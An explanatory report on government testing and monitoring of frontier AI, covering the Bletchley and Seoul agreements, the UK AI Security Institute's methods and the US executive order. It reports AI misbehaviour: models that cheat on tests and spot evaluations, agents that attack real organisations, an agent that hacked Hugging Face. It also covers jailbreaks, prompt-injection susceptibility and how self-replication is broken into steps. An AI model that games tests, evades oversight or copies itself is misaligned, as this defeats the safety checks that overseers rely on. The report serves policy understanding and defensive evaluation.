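# How governments evaluate and monitor the most serious risks from new AI systems

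## What governments agreed to check in 2023, and what checking involves

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A single model can write, program, interpret images and help plan laboratory work, so its developer cannot predict everything people will do with it. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, governments have been trying to find out whether the newest models could cause severe harm, and to monitor them afterwards.

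On 7 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that the UK would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. A week earlier, dozens of experts had warned that AI might endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons could. According to the government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the summit's purpose was for countries, companies and researchers to agree on measures to "evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI". The release did not list the risks or describe the measures.

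### The Bletchley texts

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. New Zealand added its name a year later. The signatories said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for each to develop its own policies, along with evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and expertise inside government. The wording is soft, and no signatory promised to test anything. They "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and monitor harmful capabilities, and they accept that approaches may differ with national circumstances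 and law.

The second day covered testing and involved a smaller group of ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI. China did not attend, though its vice minister of science and technology had signed the Declaration the day before. The news site Rappler reported that China did not sign the agreement on testing.

The summit's outcome was a statement by its chair, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Participants accepted that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and that developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests. Governments recognised that they have an "increasing role" in making sure outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries. Depending on their circumstances, they also plan to invest in public testing capacity, work towards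 shared methods and eventually standards, and give test results to other countries where the model will be deployed, when they can do so safely.

British government accounts of the day describe a firmer commitment than the statement does. According to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called it a historic agreement and said of the companies that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". But no company promises in the statement to hand over a model. The companies separately told Britain that its new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, AISI) could test their models before deployment. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out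 in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, AISI has no legal power to compel this access, so it still depends on the companies' goodwill.

Both texts leave the hard parts open:

- They contain no capability threshold, meaning a stated level of ability at which extra checks or protections apply.
- Developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but no company has to submit a model, report an incident or wait for a result.
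- Governments are to see that outside evaluations happen. Who picks the evaluator, and who judges whether a result is acceptable, the texts do not settle.
- Nothing follows from a bad result: no delay, no recall, no penalty.

The chair's summary also records proposals from participants who wanted more, which were put off. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Another suggestion was a set of "gates", under which governments would presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe. A further proposal was for governments to test models early in training.

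At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments on thresholds for severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AI policy archive AGORA, contains the text. Each company would publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company assesses for itself whether a model's risks are below the thresholds. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said that they also planned to identify thresholds for severe risks and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describes these plans. China took part in the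 Seoul talks but did not sign the ministers' statement.

### Evaluation and monitoring

An evaluation is a planned test in which someone gives a model tasks and records what it does. For example, testers might check whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw, or whether it refuses to help with a pathogen even when the request is disguised in ten different ways. Evaluations can measure a model's abilities, its behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive, or the strength of its safeguards, which are meant to stop it from giving dangerous help or acting outside its instructions. Testers often check safeguards by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking the model to find inputs that get past them.

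A model's ability is hard to measure because a model that fails a task may lack the skill, or the testers may have prompted it badly, given it no tools or allowed it too little computing time. Working to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks a skill unless the testers have done a good deal of it.

Monitoring means continuing to observe models, their use, incidents and trends, without setting tasks for the models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, distinguishes two forms. In post-deployment monitoring, developers and governments track how a model performs and what effects it has. Ecosystem monitoring is the wider study of how people use AI systems and with what results. Both draw on incident reporting, in which someone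 tells an authority or the public that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.

Testers can evaluate a model long after its release, and a company can monitor a model it never releases, so the release date does not distinguish evaluation from monitoring. A series of evaluations can also serve as monitoring. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly compared the hacking skills of leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models. It found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. For a government, this gap is roughly how much warning it has between a dangerous skill appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one, which nobody can withdraw.

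### The risks that governments single out

The Declaration's signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's roundtable notes from the summit's first day, explains their reasoning most clearly. One group concluded that models of GPT-4's generation made it slightly easier for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, and that the risk would grow as models became more accurate and easier to obtain. Many people have lacked the skill to do great damage, and the worry is that a model that supplies it removes an obstacle for all of them at once.

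Biological and chemical weapons rank high because the possible harm is so large. Ministers at Seoul cited meaningful help to non-state actors in making or using such weapons as an example of a severe risk. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several companies had added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, since companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations.

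Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The Bletchley roundtable on this risk, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, found the systems of 2023 fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the world. It also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from later systems. The reasons it gave for thinking systems easy to control have since become much weaker. AI agents, which plan and use tools with little supervision, are now common across industries, and by November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri were describing headlines about agents hacking governments. The Seoul ministers had by then said that AI systems could pose a severe risk by evading human oversight, whether through deception or by copying themselves without permission.

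The Bletchley and Seoul texts don't mention AI that automates AI research, but it is on the list now because companies are openly pursuing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman as aiming for "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. It matters mostly because it could worsen the other risks by making abilities in hacking or biology grow faster than anyone can test for them. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Weeks later, according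 to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026), Anthropic asked the US Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones.

This selection has always had critics. Participants in another Bletchley roundtable said that existing AI already threatened democracy, civil rights and equality, and those at the summit disagreed about which risks should come first. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the focus further in their 2026 report, which covers only risks at the frontier and omits the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental questions included in the 2025 edition.

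### What a government could see at each stage

Developers first train a model on vast amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Some rent the computing power, so a supplier may also know that a large run is under way. Finding out what the model can do requires access to the developer's records. These include snapshots of the model's parameters at set points and the change history of the training code, both listed in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). Testers could run evaluations on the snapshots. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests doing so during training as well as after it, to identify threats sooner, though a half-trained model may score well below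 the finished one.

The next stage is often internal deployment, the developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it is ever released. Kwon and Casper explain why this stage matters more than it might seem. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. The model may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and use other AI systems, none of which an outside customer's chatbot can do. Governments see almost nothing of this stage, because there are no customers to complain and no outside researchers to test the system. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

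By January 2026, laws had begun to cover this stage, but only to a limited extent. Kwon and Casper report that California and New York both require companies to summarize internal use every quarter and to report incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. They add that neither state has an independent way to verify what companies tell it. Under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, companies must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, but the detailed report on a model is due only when they put it on the market.

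The Bletchley statement was mainly about testing before release. This depends on developers giving outside testers access to a model before the public gets it, and how much access they get varies. A tester who can only send questions to the finished product learns whether the safeguards hold. To learn what the model could do without them, the tester needs a version with the safeguards off, and for some work perhaps the model's parameters. The developer's unredacted red-team reports would show which attacks its own staff tried and how the model responded. Even with full access, test results have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

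Once a model is released, a government can test the public version without asking permission, and users, journalists and rival firms start finding faults. The options for dealing with a fault depend on how the model was released. A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can change or withdraw it. A company cannot do this with an open-weight model, which is why the Bletchley roundtable on unpredictable advances singled out such models for particular concern.

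Monitoring mostly takes place after a model is released. The developer of a closed model holds logs of who used it, what they asked and what security events occurred, and a government could request these or rely on incident reports. The developer has no such logs when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine. Developers also keep updating their systems and connecting them to new tools and data, so a test from before release can describe a version that people no longer use.

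### Where the views divide

The oldest dispute is over who should do the checking. The companies know their models best but also have the most to lose from a bad result. A state institute, a security agency with secret knowledge of weapons, a regulator or a private assessor would each bring something the companies lack, but each would need access the companies control. Governments also have to decide whether to check models jointly and, if so, whether to include China.

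People disagree just as sharply about what powers evaluators should have. AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements", whereas Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said at the close of the Bletchley summit that voluntary commitments would mean little without more accountability. The timing of checks has become more contentious as companies use models internally. A check at release comes too late if the harm begins in the laboratory, but a check during training gives outsiders access to a company's most secret work. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may withhold details of the results from the public if disclosure would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighs the benefit, though they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Voters and foreign governments would then have to accept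 the findings without seeing the details.

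## The case for a state research institute that tests by agreement

A government that wants to know what a new AI model can do could hire people who understand such models as well as the developers do, and ask the developers for access. The team would grant no licences and impose no fines. Companies would get expert testing of their products, and the government would learn of dangerous abilities early. People who favour this approach think that, for now, it gives governments more information than a law would, and sooner. They point to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) as the example to follow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar organisations, often with British help.

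### AISI's staff, money and agreements

The AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, and began evaluating models straight away. *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its publications, records its rapid growth. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, hired 23 researchers in about four months and started testing models before their release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. It now has over 100 technical staff and tells applicants that it can "operate like a startup" inside government.

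The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, not a separate agency. Its website still describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, merged that department with the business department in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that, two months later, ministers admitted parts of the old department had still not been reassigned. AISI has also had a more direct link to Downing Street. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung, who helped to found it, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed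 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The Budget of 28 October 2026 gave AISI an additional £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports this figure and £100 million for a new national AI Biosecurity Lab. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a figure of £500 million, but that sum also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

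AISI gets access to models through voluntary arrangements. In late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In September 2025 it described continuing work with the same two companies to find weaknesses in their safeguards. It reached a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and an agreement with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft agreement covers tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards, as well as research on how society can withstand AI's harms.

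### An evaluation from start to finish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first has to choose which models to test. In its first year, it concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general ability. It needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased closed model, and the two must agree on what AISI will receive, when, and who will see the results.

Confidentiality is a large part of the arrangement. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that, until December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It also keeps its most sensitive tasks secret. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained that AISI would withhold detailed results and methods to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to pass them, and a would-be attacker could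 learn from them.

AISI's access to models varies. It usually uses an API, which lets its software send tasks to a model while the model's parameters stay on the company's computers. Sometimes it gets a snapshot of the model before release, or a version whose safeguards differ from the public one's. In its cyber tests, AISI switches off some safety filters and gives models access to the open internet. Developers may also share internal documents, such as a description of how their safeguards work, so that testers don't have to figure this out themselves. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker calls the access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave for safeguard work "deep". But AISI often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on AISI's own examples), although anyone who stole the model's parameters could.

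The next task is to choose a threat and divide it into steps. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists largely the same risks that governments single out. A state institute can add what its security services know about how attackers work. For self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, AISI's testers identified four stages: obtaining the model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. They then turned each stage into a set of tasks, one of which requires the model to pass the identity checks that a financial service makes on new customers.

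AISI has human experts attempt many of the tasks, or estimate how long they would take, so that it can compare the model with people. It grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from technical non-expert through apprentice (one to three years in the field) to expert (at least ten years).

The next step is elicitation. A model on its own only produces text, so testers add software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, use tools and work through long tasks in stages. In one experiment, AISI's engineers spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold by changing its instructions, its command-line tool and the way it handled long tasks. The model's success rate on a development set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and the new scaffold needed about 13% of the computing budget of an unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate.

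For scoring, AISI normally has each model attempt each task ten times. Three successes give a success rate of 0.3 on that task, and the model's score is the average over all tasks. The standard error, a measure of how far chance might have moved that average, is

SEM = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the success rates and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.04, or four percentage points. More attempts at the same tasks would reduce it only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the testers happened to choose. Staff also examine transcripts of the runs, since a model can reach the right answer by cheating, as all five models did in the tests that Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, describes.

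Finally, AISI tells the developer what it found. For chemical and biological risks, it also compares the model's abilities with the developer's own risk thresholds. The developer decides what to do next. If the testers have broken the safeguards, the developer can block that attack, train the model to refuse more reliably, or add a second model that monitors conversations and stops harmful answers. AISI can then attack the new version.

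### What the different tests measure

The simplest tests are question sets. AISI has one for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or similar experience scored only 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Such sets are easy to repeat on every new model, and software marks the answers, but they measure knowledge more than the ability to use it.

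Longer written tasks are closer to real laboratory work. AISI asks a model for a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, and other AI models mark it out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and could not work. To check the marks, AISI had people try selected protocols in a laboratory.

Agent tasks require the model to act, for example by designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. In the easy version of this task, the testers tell the model which database entries to fetch. In the hard version, it has to work out which fragments it needs and where to find them. By late 2025, models could find the sequences even from vague instructions, but they struggled to complete the design. For example, they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

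A cyber range is a practice network of computers built to resemble a target. Unlike a collection of separate puzzles, it tests whether a model can link skills. The model moves through the range by finding "flags", short pieces of text that prove it has completed a stage of the attack. One of AISI's ranges has nine flags. In 2025, models increasingly found the easiest of the first three but seldom found the other two. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. The second was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

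These tests don't show how much a model helps a person, so AISI also runs uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In one, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the success rate with a model would be about 54%, with an interval from about 41% to 66%. That is a large effect, but it applies to writing a protocol, not to carrying one out.

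AISI also found that novices in the laboratory could succeed at hard tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who consulted it more succeeded more often. The second finding does not establish that consulting the model more caused the success, because diligent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

When AISI's specialists red-team safeguards, they look for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's refusals across a wide range of harmful subjects. The main measure is how long an expert needs to find one. AISI has found one in every system it has tested, so the useful comparison is between safeguards that take an expert ten minutes to break and those that take several hours. A novice would need far longer.

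### What the testing has produced

The fullest public account of the results is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whose first edition, published in December 2025, is still the current one. It draws on two years of tests and more than 30 models. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents it as a summary meant to cut through hype and misinformation. It names no company or model in its results, so readers can follow the field as a whole but cannot learn which developer did badly. The main measures of ability all rose steeply:

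| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time, in expert working time | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
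| Success on 11 simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Score on biology questions, relative to experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |

Some of these figures are out of date. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 AISI shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI also warned from the start that it might be underestimating what models could do, because it limits their computing time and doesn't always build a special scaffold.

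The most direct evidence that testing by agreement makes models safer comes from safeguard tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its expert broke the first system's defences against biological misuse in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new kind of attack. AISI links the progress to extra defences that several companies had introduced, including better refusal training, live monitoring of conversations and more effort to find and repair jailbreaks. AISI's own attacks were part of the effort to find jailbreaks, but how much they contributed to the improvement is unknown. Progress was also uneven, as basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and requests outside biology were often much easier to get through.

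Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. This count doesn't measure how serious the vulnerabilities were or show how many the developers fixed before release. But the developers' own staff had either missed each one or not yet fixed it.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) tools have spread further than its findings. In 2024 it released Inspect, software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now use it. In June 2026 AISI published a guide to the rest of its technical system so that other organisations could build "their own AISI".

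### The argument for agreement

One argument for testing by agreement is speed. Three years after Bletchley, Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) has already tested dozens of models. It can also change its tests without asking Parliament. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, some of the agents it was testing attacked real people and organisations on the live internet. Two months later, AISI published a new evaluation that measured how often models attempt unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations. A regulator with a test written into law would probably have needed longer.

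AISI has also attracted talented staff, although it pays less than the companies they could work for. Its senior people include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director describes experts from around the world who "answered the call" (Beaumont, 2025). Public spirit is surely part of the reason, but AISI's recruitment page also advertises substantial computing resources and priority access to top models. Researchers who want to study unreleased systems without working for a developer have few other places to go. Companies' cooperation therefore helps AISI attract good staff, who in turn give companies a reason to cooperate.

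One argument for testing by agreement is that companies reveal more to a colleague than to an inspector. *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the then director of the AI Security Institute (AISI) said developers shared unreleased models, though no regulation required it, because they wanted to know about any dangers in them. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the exchange is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. If a bad result could lead to a fine or a ban, a company's lawyers would have good reason to limit what its engineers showed the testers.

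This is plausible, and AISI's access to early model snapshots and versions with weakened safeguards supports it. But the evidence comes from companies that chose to take part. A developer that cared less about safety, or had more to hide, could decline, and AISI's results would not reveal its absence.

The last argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, wants Britain to legislate on AI but concedes that there is major uncertainty about what future systems will be able to do, how best to evaluate them and therefore what the law should require. AISI researchers found in 2026 that raising the limit on a model's computing time changed which tasks it could solve. A law that had fixed the limit a year earlier would have required everyone to run a test that missed the abilities revealed by the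 higher limit.

In October 2026 the AI Security Institute said it wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort rather than mandate requirements. In that effort, developers and others work out good technical practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute admitted in the same statement that progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems".

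Waiting for the science to settle is a problem because it may not settle while models keep improving. AISI's director said in 2025 that people should not expect mature standards for today's systems when developers were already looking ahead to far more disruptive ones. The same could be true every year. Supporters of testing by agreement have a good case for learning before legislating, but they have not said what they would need to learn before it was time for rules.

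So far the British government has kept to this approach, even as its language has become more urgent. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote about the growing risks in a letter dated 29 November 2026. The next day, Burnham warned that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". He asked companies to be transparent, offered them independent evaluation by AISI, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

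*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls AISI's work "invaluable" and credits voluntary cooperation and access to talent with making it possible. It says both should be protected, but it also lists AISI's lack of a legal right to access models among ten gaps in Britain's defences. Shortly before the report, in September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed.

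## The case for classified testing by security agencies

The American reviews that delayed AISI's access in September 2026 reflect a different view of who should do the testing. On this view, the gravest AI risks are matters of national security. A model that can break into an electricity company's network is closer to a weapon than to a consumer product, and the best people to test it are those who already know how hostile states attack such networks and which systems would fail. Much of that knowledge is secret. AISI gets some of it from Britain's security services, but the United States has gone further by putting an intelligence agency in charge of the central decision.

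The Trump administration had favoured fast innovation with few guardrails. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements that Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp break with that approach. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block their release. The order President Trump signed four weeks after the announcement came close to what these officials wanted.

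### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers testing. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a system. The NSA is the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, and CISA defends civilian networks.

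Under section 3(a), they must develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of tests and scores, to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. Read strictly, this covers only the choice of threshold, but lawyers and policy analysts generally take it to cover the decision on each model as well.

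Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

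The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to those other partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If a developer planned to share a model with banks and electricity companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The order sets no minimum or maximum for how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can decline to take part, and the NSA's designation does not by itself stop a release.

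An earlier section of the order sets up a way to act on what testers find. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that the flaws are real and distribute patches. The order provides no new money for this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

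### From the May draft to an unpublished framework

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The final order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the chain of consultation, above the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whom the draft had named directly. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the two texts were otherwise practically the same.

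The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would begin using them. The order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold, and observers had expected to read the framework. A White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

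Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed at the White House on 4 August. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. Models under review are kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and they reportedly encouraged companies to submit nearly final models. This makes the results more relevant to the released product but leaves less time to act on them.

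Companies had commented on a draft, but at the August meeting they could not scan or photograph the final text, so some were working from memory. A month later, in another Axios *Scoop* (2026), people involved said they still did not know how to start the process, who would review the models or exactly which models it covered. One summed up the definition as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though an OpenAI agent had recently hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

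CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. A week earlier, Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, had reported that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, was suing over the secrecy. It was also unclear who the trusted partners were, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that nobody outside the process knew whether they could include foreign governments.

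### The civilian testers: from safety institute to CAISSI

The United States already had a civilian body that tested frontier models. The government announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It placed the institute in NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose job was to help industry and protect national security. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

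The centre's job has included leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that may threaten national security throughout both changes of name. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* currently lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to focus on. The centre's listed duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an unusual task for a testing laboratory.

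The centre gets early access to models by agreement, as AISI does. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, promising access to major new models before and after release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The centre's leadership has changed quickly. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a letter that one head had lasted four days in April and the next had resigned in July after three months.

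Most of the evaluations the centre has published since 2025 concern Chinese models. Many of these models are open-weight, so the centre can run them on its own servers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the first evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

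In 2026 the centre began to estimate how far Chinese models lag behind. CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI then rescales ability into points, with 200 points roughly tripling the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks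 implied a gap of about two.

CAISI (2026) found a smaller gap for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It judged the model similar overall to an American model released six months earlier, and similar in cyber ability to one released four months earlier. CAISI also found strengths in the Chinese models. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

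The centre tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with AISI, and they published the results a week after the model's release, before its weights were due to become public. They gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never turned one into an attack that could run any code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

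That was quick by the centre's past standards. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that the centre tested an earlier DeepSeek model within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

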